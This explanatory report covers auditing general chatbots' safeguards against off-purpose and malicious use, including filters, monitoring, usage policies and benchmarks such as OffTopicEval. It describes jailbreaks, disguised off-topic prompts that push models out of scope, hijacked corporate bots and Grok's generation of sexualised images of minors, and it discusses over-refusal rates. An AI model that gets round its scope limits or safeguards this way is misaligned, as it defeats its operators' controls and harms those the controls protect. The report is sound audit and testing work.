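# Auditing the safeguards of general-purpose AI chatbots against off-purpose and malicious use

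## What a safeguard audit examines

A general-purpose chatbot answers messages on almost any subject using a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict how writing continues. The best-known examples are ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The company that makes and runs a chatbot is its provider. Deploying organisations, such as shops, banks and schools, rent the underlying models to build their own assistants. Neither providers nor deploying organisations can list in advance what people will ask for, so both rely on safeguards, which are measures that stop or limit unwanted uses. A safeguard audit tries to find out whether those measures are sound and whether they work.

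Off-purpose use is use outside what the provider or deploying organisation meant the chatbot for, with no intent to harm. For example, a student might get the assistant on a shoe shop's website to write a history essay, leaving the shop to pay for the computing. Someone who talks to a general chatbot every night as if to a therapist also means no harm, but the possible harm is much worse and falls on the user. Whether this counts as off-purpose depends on what the provider has said the product is for, and very little is off-purpose for a product meant for nearly everything. Malicious use is use by someone who intends to harm others or break the law, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot draft text messages in a bank's name.

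Published work does not always distinguish off-purpose use from malicious use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines misuse as any use that differs from a system's intended purpose, malicious or not, and lists emotional dependence on chatbots under a separate heading. The distinction matters to an auditor because the two kinds of user respond differently to a first refusal. A student using the chatbot off-purpose will probably give up and go to another website, but a fraudster will come back, perhaps under another name, so a safeguard against fraudsters has to withstand repeated attempts.

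### The path of a message

The fraudster's request would typically go through an account check first, though providers differ in which safeguards they run and in what order. The provider may let anyone use the chatbot, require users to sign in, or verify their identity, and may reserve some abilities for users it has vetted. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of medical researchers who need franker answers about pathogens than the public gets. An input filter, which is a separate program, then scores the message and allows, flags or blocks it. Some filters are language models given a plain instruction to classify text as harmful or not. Others are models trained only for this job, which take longer to set up but can cost less per message.

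A message that passes the filter reaches the model together with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the provider or deploying organisation. Users usually do not see this prompt, as Clifford notes in *Preventing AI Misuse*. The shoe shop would use it to keep its assistant on the subject of shoes. The model itself may also decline a request, which is called a refusal. Developers train models to refuse mainly through fine-tuning, a further round of training on examples of bad requests with proper answers, or on people's ratings of the model's own answers.

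If the model does write the scam, an output filter may still catch it. Some output filters score the text while the model is producing it and can cut it off partway. The provider can block the reply, alter it or end the session. If the message reaches the user, the provider still has a log of it. Monitoring is the review of conversations and account behaviour during or after use, and it relies heavily on that log. Programs look for patterns, and people read some of what the programs flag. In Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, authorised employees review flagged content when the automated score is too uncertain. Enforcement is the action the provider then takes against the user, which can range from a warning through reduced access to a ban and, in severe cases, a report to the police.

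Reviewing logs later can catch misuse that a filter cannot. A request to write a text message in a bank's name could come from the bank's marketing staff or from a fraudster, and a filter cannot reliably tell which from the wording alone. Forty such requests for six different banks from one new account are more suspicious. But logs are records of private conversations, and if a provider keeps fewer of them to protect its users' privacy, an auditor has less to examine.

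The Forum's account is about weapons, serious cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own. It does not establish that any provider runs all these layers against petty fraud, so an auditor must first find out which ones exist.

### Three questions about one safeguard

An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria, by someone independent of the people responsible for what is being audited. Each criterion must be specific enough that evidence can show whether it holds. For example, an auditor can test "A trained reviewer opens every conversation within one day of the fraud filter flagging it", but "The provider takes fraud seriously" is too vague to test. The auditor may come from an outside firm or from a department that answers to the company's board instead of to the product team. In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023)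 favour outside auditors, arguing that in-house auditors may collude with colleagues and that managers may ignore advice that threatens the business. They concede that outsiders find it harder to access internal processes.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. The designation subjects ChatGPT's search function to duties that include risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks and independent audits (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). OpenAI, the provider, had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, 2026).

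Financial auditors, who call safeguards controls, do not ask in one go whether a control is any good. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) is a framework for designing, implementing and operating controls, and each of those verbs gives an auditor a question. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress, whose investigators also run covert tests.)

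To assess a safeguard's design, auditors consider whether it would achieve its aim if everything went to plan. *Communications About Control Deficiencies in an Audit of Financial Statements*, an older standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, defines a design as deficient if a necessary control is missing, or if the control would miss its objective even when it operates as designed. To assess implementation, auditors check whether the safeguard is in place in the product people use. To assess operation, they check whether it works over weeks and months, in the hands of people with the authority and skill to carry it out.

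Suppose a provider adopts the one-day rule for flagged conversations and lets reviewers suspend any account that turns out to be fraudulent. If followed, these rules should catch a good deal of misuse. The auditor finds the filter running in the live product, a review queue, and four reviewers with the right permissions, so the safeguard is well designed and in place. The auditor then samples 100 flagged conversations from the last quarter's log and finds that reviewers opened 31 within a day, 40 later, and 29 never, because a new feature had tripled the number of flags and the provider had not added staff.

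The numbers are invented, but companies do fail this way. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites the US credit bureau Equifax. It had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but still left known security holes open until attackers used them in 2017. Asking the staff would not reliably have exposed the unfixed holes. *Internal Control Design and Operating Effectiveness*, Open Exam Prep's study guide for the US accountancy exam, teaches that asking staff is never enough on its own to test whether a control works in practice, and that the auditor should also inspect records, watch the work or repeat it.

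Benchmarks and red teaming are better thought of as evidence for an audit, though they are often called audits themselves. A benchmark is a fixed set of test messages with a fixed way of scoring the replies, which makes it easy to compare two models, or one model before and after a change. Brundage and colleagues point out that benchmarks vary in quality, that models may have met the test items in training, and that a score may not measure what its name suggests. In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and adapt to the system's answers. This is closer to what a fraudster does, though the results depend a lot on the testers' skill. A red team might find that the fraud filter misses one in five of the scams it tried, but it would not find the 29 conversations that nobody opened.

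Developers also have to choose what these tests target. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards one at a time, to find the weak one, and together, because safeguards that each work alone can fail when combined.

### What different examiners can see

An outsider with an ordinary account has the advantage of seeing the product as customers see it, but can examine only its replies. When a request fails, the outsider usually cannot tell whether a filter blocked it or the model refused. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators were in this position at the end of 2025.

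Outsiders who cannot send messages by program must type them by hand or test a copy, which is a public model given the chatbot's instructions. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) discusses when using a copy is reasonable. A copy may be adequate for studying how a chatbot treats speakers of different dialects, but it is a poor substitute for auditing safeguards because it would lack the provider's account checks and monitoring, and probably its filters.

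How testers access the models matters even when they reach the real ones. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested the therapist case directly by having a language model play vulnerable users in conversations of up to ten exchanges with each of nine chatbots. But the researchers used a programming interface (API) rather than the consumer apps, so their results show how the models reply but provide little evidence of what a provider's reviewers would do about a user in danger.

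An invited tester works under an agreement with the provider and may get access to several versions of the model and its intermediate reasoning, as well as permission to turn filters on and off. Sending the same request with the filter on and then off shows which safeguard blocked it. Some providers also provide a version with little refusal training, which shows what the model could do for a user who got past its refusals. But the tested set-up may differ from the one customers get. If a provider relaxes a filter's threshold or adds a tool, the earlier finding no longer applies to the product. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift.

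An auditor with access to records and staff can check for that. The table shows roughly what each examiner can learn at each point on the message's path, though actual agreements vary.

| Safeguard | Outsider with an ordinary account | Invited tester | Auditor with records and interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | What sign-up demands | Often little, since the provider supplies the account | Verification rules and cases |
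| Input and output filters | That a request failed, seldom why | Results with filters on and off | Live settings and their change history |
| System prompt and refusals | The wording of replies | Several model versions, some reasoning | The instructions themselves, internal test results |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Only action against the outsider's own account | Usually nothing | Logs, queue times, past incidents, reviewers' accounts of their work |

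Interviews and walkthroughs, in which the auditor traces one case from start to finish, also show where people depart from the written procedure. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a chatbot to do what its safeguards should prevent. Gomez and colleagues observe that an audit of the surrounding systems can assess whether the provider would detect a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. The auditor needs testers to measure that, because records do not show it. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four assurance levels for how much confidence a given mix of access and testing deserves.

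### Inputs that nobody can list

A loan form with ten yes-or-no questions allows 1,024 different applications, and an auditor could test every one. A ten-word chatbot message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰. Most of those are gibberish, but nobody knows beforehand which of the rest matter. A reply also depends on everything earlier in the conversation, and the same message can produce different replies on different tries. Testers therefore cannot report what percentage of possible inputs they covered, and a clean result applies only to the messages they thought to send.

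*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports on a study in which 71 auditors tested shopping assistants with help from AI agents. The agents raised the auditors' rate of successful attacks and broadened their search, but also influenced what they tried next and led them to rely on the agents' own assessments. In separate interviews, practitioners said that to act on an audit, they needed to see what it had covered and be able to reproduce the attacks.

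Auditors of an open-ended system have neither a complete list of inputs nor a single function to test against. Mökander and colleagues note that earlier technical audits mostly dealt with systems that had one function in a well-defined setting, such as detecting corporate fraud or improving the analysis of medical images. Auditors could work out what to measure from that function. A language model can serve thousands of products, and its developer knows little about where it will be used.

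A scheme published in 2023, when ChatGPT was new, proposed auditing in three layers. Governance audits would examine the provider's procedures and lines of responsibility. Model audits would test the language model after its initial training and before release, and application audits would keep checking the products that others built on it. Each layer would inform the others. For example, an application audit needs the provider to have a plan for monitoring after release, which only a governance audit can verify. The scheme does not fully cover the safeguards that a message passes through, since filters and account monitoring have no layer of their own. It also leaves malicious use largely to governance audits of licence terms and access rules, while the example properties it gives for model audits are performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness.

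Two years later, Gomez and colleagues redefined the layers as model, system and governance. The model layer covers refusals and filters. The system layer covers access, logging, monitoring and incident response, with tests in the live product. They expect findings about the model to go out of date fastest, because new jailbreaks keep appearing, and findings about governance to last longest.

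## Usage policies as audit criteria

An auditor needs criteria before testing anything, and an obvious source is the provider's usage policy, which publishes the rules on what people may do with the chatbot. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to the analysis site ConductAtlas. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers Grok, dates from 14 August. SpaceXSI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX. Elon Musk announced the new name in October, Chu reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026). Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the oldest of the four, last modified on 17 December 2024.

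### What the policies contain

Each document is mostly a list of banned uses. All four providers ban fraud, the sexual exploitation of children, and attempts to bypass their safeguards. OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic and SpaceXSI allow jailbreaking only with their permission. An outside auditor who doesn't ask first could therefore lose the account mid-audit.

Usage policies vary a lot in detail. OpenAI's covers fraud in one line: "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". Anthropic's section on fraudulent and predatory practices has nine entries, including phishing websites, forged employment records and pyramid schemes.

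Providers allow some uses only under certain conditions, mostly where the model's output could affect whether someone gets a loan, a job or medical treatment. Anthropic requires a qualified person with the authority to change such a recommendation to review it, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. It waives the review, where the law permits, for decisions wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim. OpenAI requires human review of automated high-stakes actions in areas including insurance, and mentions no such waiver. An insurer that has a model approve and pay claims without human review could therefore meet Anthropic's review requirement but would probably breach OpenAI's policy.

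Businesses that build on a model have further duties. Anthropic's policy requires consumer chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface. OpenAI requires prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, but not for ordinary products like the shoe shop's assistant. In November 2022, it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and switched to monitoring for violations.

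None of the four policies forbids a student from using the shoe shop's assistant to write a history essay, unless the student passes the essay off as unaided work. The shop has to set its own limit on such off-purpose use.

Providers tend to state age limits in their terms of service. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to be at least 13, or the minimum age at which people in their country can consent to such services, and to have a parent's or guardian's permission if they are under 18. An age limit does little if the provider never checks users' ages. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media for families, gave Grok an overall risk rating of "Unacceptable" in January 2026. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) lists poor age verification among the reasons. Apple's store rated the app as suitable from age 13.

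### What a policy does on its own

Usage policies are usually part of a contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for example, include the usage policy by name. A user who breaks the rules gives the provider grounds to suspend the account or even sue. In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, 2026).

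A chatbot's terms of service may not bind its users. In October 2026 a federal court in California found that Grok's sign-up page did not display the terms conspicuously enough to bind a man who had opened a free account. A week earlier, a court in New York had enforced X's terms against a user who had clicked "Got It" on a notice of changes. The law professor Eric Goldman describes both cases in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (2026) and is unsure whether that notice would have survived a challenge from a competent lawyer. Both disputes were about where a case should be heard, not banned uses. But an auditor whose criteria assume that users have agreed to the policy should check how the sign-up page presents it.

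Even a binding policy does not stop users from asking for what it prohibits. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that around the start of 2026, Grok produced sexualised images of minors for users of X, although xAI's policy prohibited the sexualisation of children. For an auditor, the policy is therefore a statement of what the safeguards should achieve.

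### From "no fraud" to a testable sentence

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, gives developers a five-step process for assessing safeguards against misuse. An auditor can use the process to check a developer's work, or carry out the early steps if the developer has not.

The process starts with a statement of what the safeguards must achieve. In the institute's example, a rule that users may not use the model for malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the company's safeguards prevent them from doing so. The institute recommends that the statement also name the threat actors, meaning the kinds of people the safeguards should stop, and any assumptions.

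For fraud, this would give "Safeguards must prevent users from committing fraud with the chatbot." It is hard to see any provider meeting that, since a single success by a single expert would break it. It is also too broad to test, because fraud covers everything from fake invoices to pyramid schemes. So the auditor has to narrow it. For the fraudster who wants text messages in a bank's name, the criterion might be:

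> Twenty testers with no programming skill each use one new free account in the consumer app for up to eight hours. No more than one of them obtains 50 different ready-to-send text messages that appear to come from a real bank and ask for login details.

Someone could dispute each of these details. The eight-hour limit is based on the assumption that a petty fraudster who has got nowhere after a working day will give up and write the messages by hand. The threshold for failure is 50 messages because anyone can write one scam text, and the chatbot adds volume and variety. But one convincing message sent to 10,000 phones could do as much harm, and an auditor who finds that more realistic should set the threshold at one.

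The auditor should record the assumptions behind the criterion alongside it. For this criterion, they might be that testers may look for advice online, that the filters run at the settings customers get, and that a suspended fraudster cannot easily open another account. If new accounts turn out to be very easy to open, suspending an account achieves little, and a pass on this criterion is worth much less. The auditor also needs a criterion for legitimate requests, such as a bank asking for help writing warnings to its customers, because a chatbot that refused every message mentioning a bank would pass this criterion.

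Next comes a list of the safeguards that are supposed to meet the requirement. The institute distinguishes three kinds:

- System safeguards stop people who already have access from getting harmful output. Against the bank messages, these would be refusals and filters.
- Access safeguards keep threat actors out altogether, for example through sign-up checks and bans.
- Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time, such as a routine for updating the fraud filter as scams change.

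If the provider's list for bank messages contains only refusals, the auditor knows that one successful jailbreak is enough to defeat it.

In the remaining steps, the developer gathers evidence that the safeguards suffice, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim. The AI Security Institute wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of the final justification, written as a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

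### Checking the documents

Before anyone sends a test message, an auditor with access to records can go through the policy rule by rule, looking for a safeguard, an owner, a log and a test behind each one. For an invented provider, part of the result might look like this:

| Rule | Safeguard | Owner | Log | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fraud | Refusals, output filter, account suspension | Head of fraud policy | Filter flags, suspensions | Monthly red teaming |
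| Human review of automated credit decisions | Contract clause | Legal department | None | None |
| No users under 13 | Question at sign-up | Nobody named | Birth dates entered | None |

The documentation for the fraud rule is in order. Only a contract clause enforces the credit rule, which is understandable because the provider cannot see whether a lender's staff read the model's recommendations before acting on them. The lender has that evidence, so the auditor should either examine it there or report that nobody has checked. For the age rule, the log contains only the birth dates that users typed, so it does not show whether children entered their real ones.

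Exceptions to usage policies also need records. OpenAI grants them case by case, for a particular partner, use and set of conditions. Anthropic has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and may tailor its restrictions in government contracts. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that a check on the user, such as institutional affiliation, is harder to fake than context the user writes into a message, which is a reason for arrangements like these. An auditor can list every account with relaxed safeguards in the live system and look for the matching approval, then work from the approvals to check that no account's safeguards are relaxed further than its approval allows.

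Google's exceptions would be harder to trace because its policy does not explain who decides on them or how. Google may make them for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms.

The auditor then compares the published policy with the internal rules for filters and reviewers. Some differences are deliberate. Anthropic warns that a block does not by itself mean that the user broke the policy, so its filters presumably stop some permitted uses. That is defensible if someone has written down why. A ban that appears in the policy but is missing from both the filter's instructions and the reviewers' handbook is more worrying.

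Comparing dates can quickly reveal gaps between a usage policy and the handbook its reviewers follow. OpenAI announced its latest changes on 21 October 2026, a month before they took effect, so a handbook last edited in September probably does not cover them. Numbers can also be missing. Google warns on the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that repeated violations may lead to restrictions, and reviewers need to know how many violations count as repeated.

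The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* on 22 June 2026. The guidelines accompany its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of safeguards and management practices. One entry requires the provider to validate, filter, modify or block inputs as necessary, in line with its own policies and the law. To check this, auditors confirm that the provider has a documented process and technical mechanisms for doing so, regularly runs red-teaming exercises, uses the findings to make improvements, and tracks effectiveness with specific metrics.

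Other parts of the guidelines would make it harder for a provider to show auditors only its best work. Auditors compare the provider's inventory of models with training logs and deployment records before they draw a sample, and verify that the provider has retested models after fixing a problem. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) are for businesses that build on someone else's model. Auditors who follow them map legal and contractual obligations, including the underlying model's licence terms. At the lender, this should reveal the duty to review credit decisions.

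Records can be complete while the safeguards are poor. The input-filtering procedure sets no pass mark, so a provider whose red team succeeds nine times in ten could satisfy it by documenting the attacks and making some improvements. Records also omit misuse that nobody noticed, so a reviewer would not see a bank scam that no filter flagged and nobody reported. A red team that tried only easy requests may also produce as tidy a report as a more thorough one.

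### Vague terms and different rules

SpaceXSI lets people use its service to "be a good human" and forbids "critically harming" human life, but it is unclear whether a dangerous crash diet would count as critical harm. OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly forbid promoting eating disorders, which gives the auditor a starting point.

Vague wording lets a provider act against abuse that nobody foresaw. But nobody can test a vague rule until the provider explains how it applies the rule, and that explanation is most likely to be in the internal guidance for reviewers. The auditor can also ask two reviewers to judge separately which of the same 100 conversations break the rule. If they agree on only 60, an outside tester probably cannot tell whether the safeguards enforce the rule.

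Providers also ban different things. Anthropic prohibits all erotic chats, and Google prohibits content created for pornography or sexual gratification. OpenAI prohibits non-consensual intimate content and the sexualisation of minors but has no general ban on sexual content. SpaceXSI's bans on sexual content concern real people and children. An explicit story about two fictional adults would therefore count as a safeguard failure for Claude but possibly not for ChatGPT. Ranking providers by how well they enforce their own rules would be misleading because the rules differ so much.

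### A benchmark built from policies

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) based the test *AIR-BENCH 2024* on 8 government regulations from the EU, the US and China and 16 company policies, which they broke down into 314 narrow risk categories within 45 broader groups. Language models drafted prompts for each category, people revised them, and further rewording brought the total to 5,694. Of the three existing benchmarks the researchers compared, the broadest covered only 71% of the 45 groups, and none covered automated decisions about people.

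The researchers tested 22 models, all now long out of date, and measured how often each refused. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89% of the prompts, and Databricks's DBRX Instruct refused 15%. They also tested models against their makers' own policies. Anthropic's Claude 3 models refused over 90% of the time in most areas the company's policy covered, but less than 20% of the time when the prompt asked for advice in regulated fields such as medicine and law.

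The low figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic's current policy allows advice of this kind if a qualified person reviews it. Under such a rule, a model's answer is a violation only if no qualified person reviews it, and a test of the model alone cannot detect that. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the model as the whole system, although real products may include human oversight or other checks.

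OpenAI has since updated its policy three times, in January 2025, October 2025 and October 2026. Anthropic's policy now bans sustained and needless cruelty toward its models, which none of the 45 groups covers. Zeng and colleagues expected the categories to become outdated and planned regular updates.

Some later work assesses companies' documents instead of their models' replies. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from established principles of risk management. Those plans don't cover petty fraud, but the same approach would work for usage policies.

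### The company's own rules or an outside standard

A company can pass an audit against its own rules if those rules are lax. In January 2024, OpenAI removed the explicit category for military and warfare uses from its policy. Zeng and colleagues found that the two newest versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused less than 10% of the prompts in that category, which was a serious failure under the old policy but did not count as one under the new policy. The researchers interpreted the low rates as reflecting the new policy, but this is doubtful because one of the two versions, labelled 1106 for 6 November, came out two months before the policy changed.

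Still, the provider's own rules are a good place to start, because the provider can hardly dispute a standard that it wrote and published, and customers may have relied on it. If the safeguards fall short of the provider's public promises, the auditor can report that as a finding, whatever they think of the promises.

An outside standard prevents a company from setting itself an easy test, but someone has to justify that standard. The law is an obvious candidate. In November 2026 the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX under state consumer protection laws over sexually explicit deepfakes made with Grok (Chen, *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*, 2026). But laws differ between places and are easy to misinterpret when writing tests. Zeng and colleagues reported that the Claude 3 models refused an average of about 71% of requests in 11 areas that the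 EU's AI Act treats as unacceptable or high-risk, and considered this a significant gap. The Act permits high-risk uses subject to certain duties, so a model could comply fully without refusing them all.

When standards do not come from the law, a company with a low score can instead dispute how the criteria were weighted. Stelling and colleagues, for example, had to choose their 65 criteria and decide how much each should count.

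In the bank-message example, the auditor should report separately on whether the safeguards meet the provider's rule against fraud and on whether that rule is strict enough. The auditor chose the limit of one successful tester in 20, which is in neither the policy nor the law, and so has to defend it, ideally with evidence from banks or the police about how much effort fraudsters put in and how much harm 50 messages do.

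## Limits on purpose and how to test them

Tests built from a list of banned uses miss off-purpose requests, such as asking a shoe shop's assistant for a history essay, because these requests aren't banned. The auditor has to know what job the assistant is supposed to do, then check that it does that job and declines other requests.

Users have got round such limits. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes a developer who turned Pepper, the support bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, into a coding assistant and showed others how to do the same with other companies' bots. McLaughlin and Holmes, in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, report that someone got the clothing retailer Gap's chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra, the start-up that supplied the software, apologised to Gap.

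### How an organisation narrows a general model

Instructions in the system prompt usually set the limits on a chatbot's purpose. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) includes such prompts for 21 invented assistants. The prompt for BankHelper states the assistant's job (balance enquiries, card activation and general banking questions) and lists what it may and may not do. It also tells the model to resist attempts to change its rules and supplies a stock apology for out-of-scope requests.

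Models sometimes misapply an instruction, and users sometimes get them to ignore it, so an organisation may add a topic filter. One simple design in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) compares each new message with three on-topic and three off-topic examples.

The organisation can also limit how much the model writes on its own. Stanley and Lettie (2024) suggest in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* that staff approve answers to high-stakes questions in advance. In the strictest version, the model only rewords or translates approved text.

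Restricting an assistant's tools limits what it can do. Without a connection to the payment system, it cannot issue a refund, whatever a user persuades it to write, but it can still promise one. Stanley and Lettie's list of incidents includes a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1, and an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong information about a discount cost the airline more than $600 in damages. An auditor can check tool permissions in the records, but has to test the assistant to see whether it will make promises like these.

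### Testing the limits with OffTopicEval

Lei and colleagues measure operational safety, which they define as a model's ability to accept or refuse requests appropriately when it has a specific purpose.

The researchers tested each assistant on 50 in-scope questions that ChatGPT-5 wrote from that assistant's system prompt. Three people checked every question, and the researchers kept only those that all three judged to be in scope. For off-topic questions, they gave all 21 assistants the same 3,351 short items from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from anatomy to jurisprudence. A small model had screened each item against only one randomly chosen assistant, so a few nutrition questions may have been in scope for a health assistant.

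The researchers also used a language model to reword each exam question so that it looked like part of the assistant's normal work but still had the same answer. A second model compared the original and disguised versions and judged the content unchanged in about 99% of cases.

The tests covered 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in English, Chinese and Hindi, and six closed models in English only. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern matters more than the ranking. In the main comparison of 12 open-weight models, the assistants refused an average of 70% of the plain off-topic questions in English but only 26% of the disguised ones. The refusal rate fell from 99% to 29% for the largest Qwen-3 model and from 70% to 4% for Llama-3.3.

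The best closed models did much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99% of the disguised questions and Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95%, and both accepted about 95% or more of the in-scope questions. GPT-5 refused 63% of the disguised questions. But Lei and colleagues got Claude Opus and ChatGPT-5 to answer an off-topic coding question by reworking the prompt further, so they treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for operational safety.

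Answering one disguised off-topic question can make a chatbot more likely to answer a plain one next. A human-resources assistant built on Llama-3.3 refused almost every plain off-topic question in a fresh conversation, but only 53% straight after answering a disguised one. The version built on Mistral 24B still refused 99% in the same situation. A tester who starts a new conversation for every question would miss this difference.

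### Two error rates

An auditor should report both the share of in-scope questions that the assistant wrongly refuses (over-blocking) and the share of off-topic questions that it wrongly answers. Either rate is easy to reduce alone, the first by answering everything and the second by refusing everything.

Lei and colleagues combine the two into one score, the harmonic mean:

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

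The score is the harmonic mean of A, the percentage of in-scope questions accepted, and R, the average of the refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions. For GPT-5, A is 99.05 and R is (98.38 + 63.35) / 2 = 80.87, which gives a score of 89.0. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an assistant that refuses everything scores zero.

But two assistants with opposite faults can get similar scores. The table applies the error rates of two closed models from OffTopicEval to an invented week at the shoe shop, with 9,900 questions about shoes and 100 disguised off-topic requests.

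| | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Operational safety score | 79.9 | 77.1 |
| In-scope questions wrongly refused | 3.3% | 35.2% |
| Disguised off-topic questions wrongly answered | 62.7% | 7.3% |
| Shoe questions refused in the week | 330 | 3,489 |
| Off-topic requests answered in the week | 63 | 7 |

The shop would be much better off with Flash-Lite, since writing 56 extra essays would do it less harm than disappointing over 3,000 customers. A pharmacy might choose differently if the off-topic answers included medical advice.

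The mix of messages also affects how to interpret a topic filter's results. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* uses the standard measures of recall (the share of off-topic messages that the filter catches) and precision (the share of flagged messages that are off-topic). If the shop's filter made the same errors as Flash-Lite, it would flag 367 messages in the week, of which only 37 would be off-topic, a precision of 10%. On a test set with equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic messages, the same filter would have a precision of about 92%. An auditor who sees only the 92% figure should ask what share of real messages is off-topic.

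### Fixes that move the errors around

Longer instructions led to more refusals of plain off-topic questions. Llama-3.3 refused 18% of them when given only the first of its system prompt's eight paragraphs, and 71% when given all eight. It never refused more than 5% of disguised questions, however much of the prompt it had.

Lei and colleagues got a larger improvement by adding a line after the user's message that told the model to go back to its system prompt. Llama-3.3 then refused 85% of the disguised questions and still accepted 98% of the in-scope ones. But the same line made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of in-scope questions, up from 3%. In Hindi, it cut Mistral 24B's acceptance of in-scope questions from 67% to 19%.

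Another fix was to have the model restate the request in its simplest form before deciding whether to answer, which raised GPT-5's refusals of disguised questions from 63% to 75%. Adjusting the internal activations of three small models also helped somewhat, but the best settings varied by model and assistant.

Further training made the small model Qwen-3 4B worse at refusing off-topic questions. After fine-tuning on 2,000 in-scope and off-topic examples, it refused 3% of plain off-topic questions, down from 60%. An auditor who hears that an organisation has fixed its off-topic problem should therefore measure again how often the assistant answers off-topic questions and how often it refuses in-scope ones, in every language it serves.

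### Requests that are partly in scope

OffTopicEval uses clear cases, but real customers also ask borderline questions, such as whether a running shoe will cure their knee pain. The right reply describes the shoe without giving medical advice, and an auditor who records only "answered" or "refused" cannot grade it properly.

*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots for 30 invented companies on questions governed by one or more company rules. For each question, the researchers wrote down in advance what the reply had to include and avoid. Five models made errors on 2–4% of questions when a single rule applied and on 16–49% when several did. In the full test of nine models, GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate, at 16%. The researchers also put 30 questions to each of three live city chatbots, in Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and judged 44 of the 90 replies wrong.

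These rates come from questions chosen to be difficult, so they do not show how often ordinary users get a bad reply. Two models made errors on 32% of the questions from the full method, compared with 4% of those a language model wrote from the policy text alone. But it is common for more than one rule to apply, as happened in 48% of the 1,000 real conversations that people labelled for the study.

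### Whether a general chatbot has a purpose

ChatGPT has no equivalent of the shoe shop's instructions, and people use it for writing, coding, recipes and advice. If a provider has never said what its chatbot is for, an auditor learns little by calling a conversation about despair "off-purpose", but that doesn't mean there is nothing to audit.

An auditor doesn't need a stated purpose, though. A manufacturer who knows that people stand on chairs can test whether a chair tips over when they do. Similarly, an auditor can ask which uses the provider should foresee and whether the chatbot handles them safely.

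Relying on stated purpose would also let providers choose their own tests. US law treats a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease as a medical device, but exempts "general wellness" products that only encourage healthy habits. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, point out that the companion app Replika can offer to calm anxiety without claiming to treat a disorder, and so avoid the stricter rules. The app's conversations may be much the same whichever claim its provider makes.

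Mental-health support is probably the clearest example of a foreseeable use. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 people in the US who used general chatbots for it at least once a month. Ten described professional care as unaffordable or otherwise out of reach. One lived in a rural area with few therapists and had already had bad experiences with care. A notice that the chatbot is not a therapist would not give her any more options.

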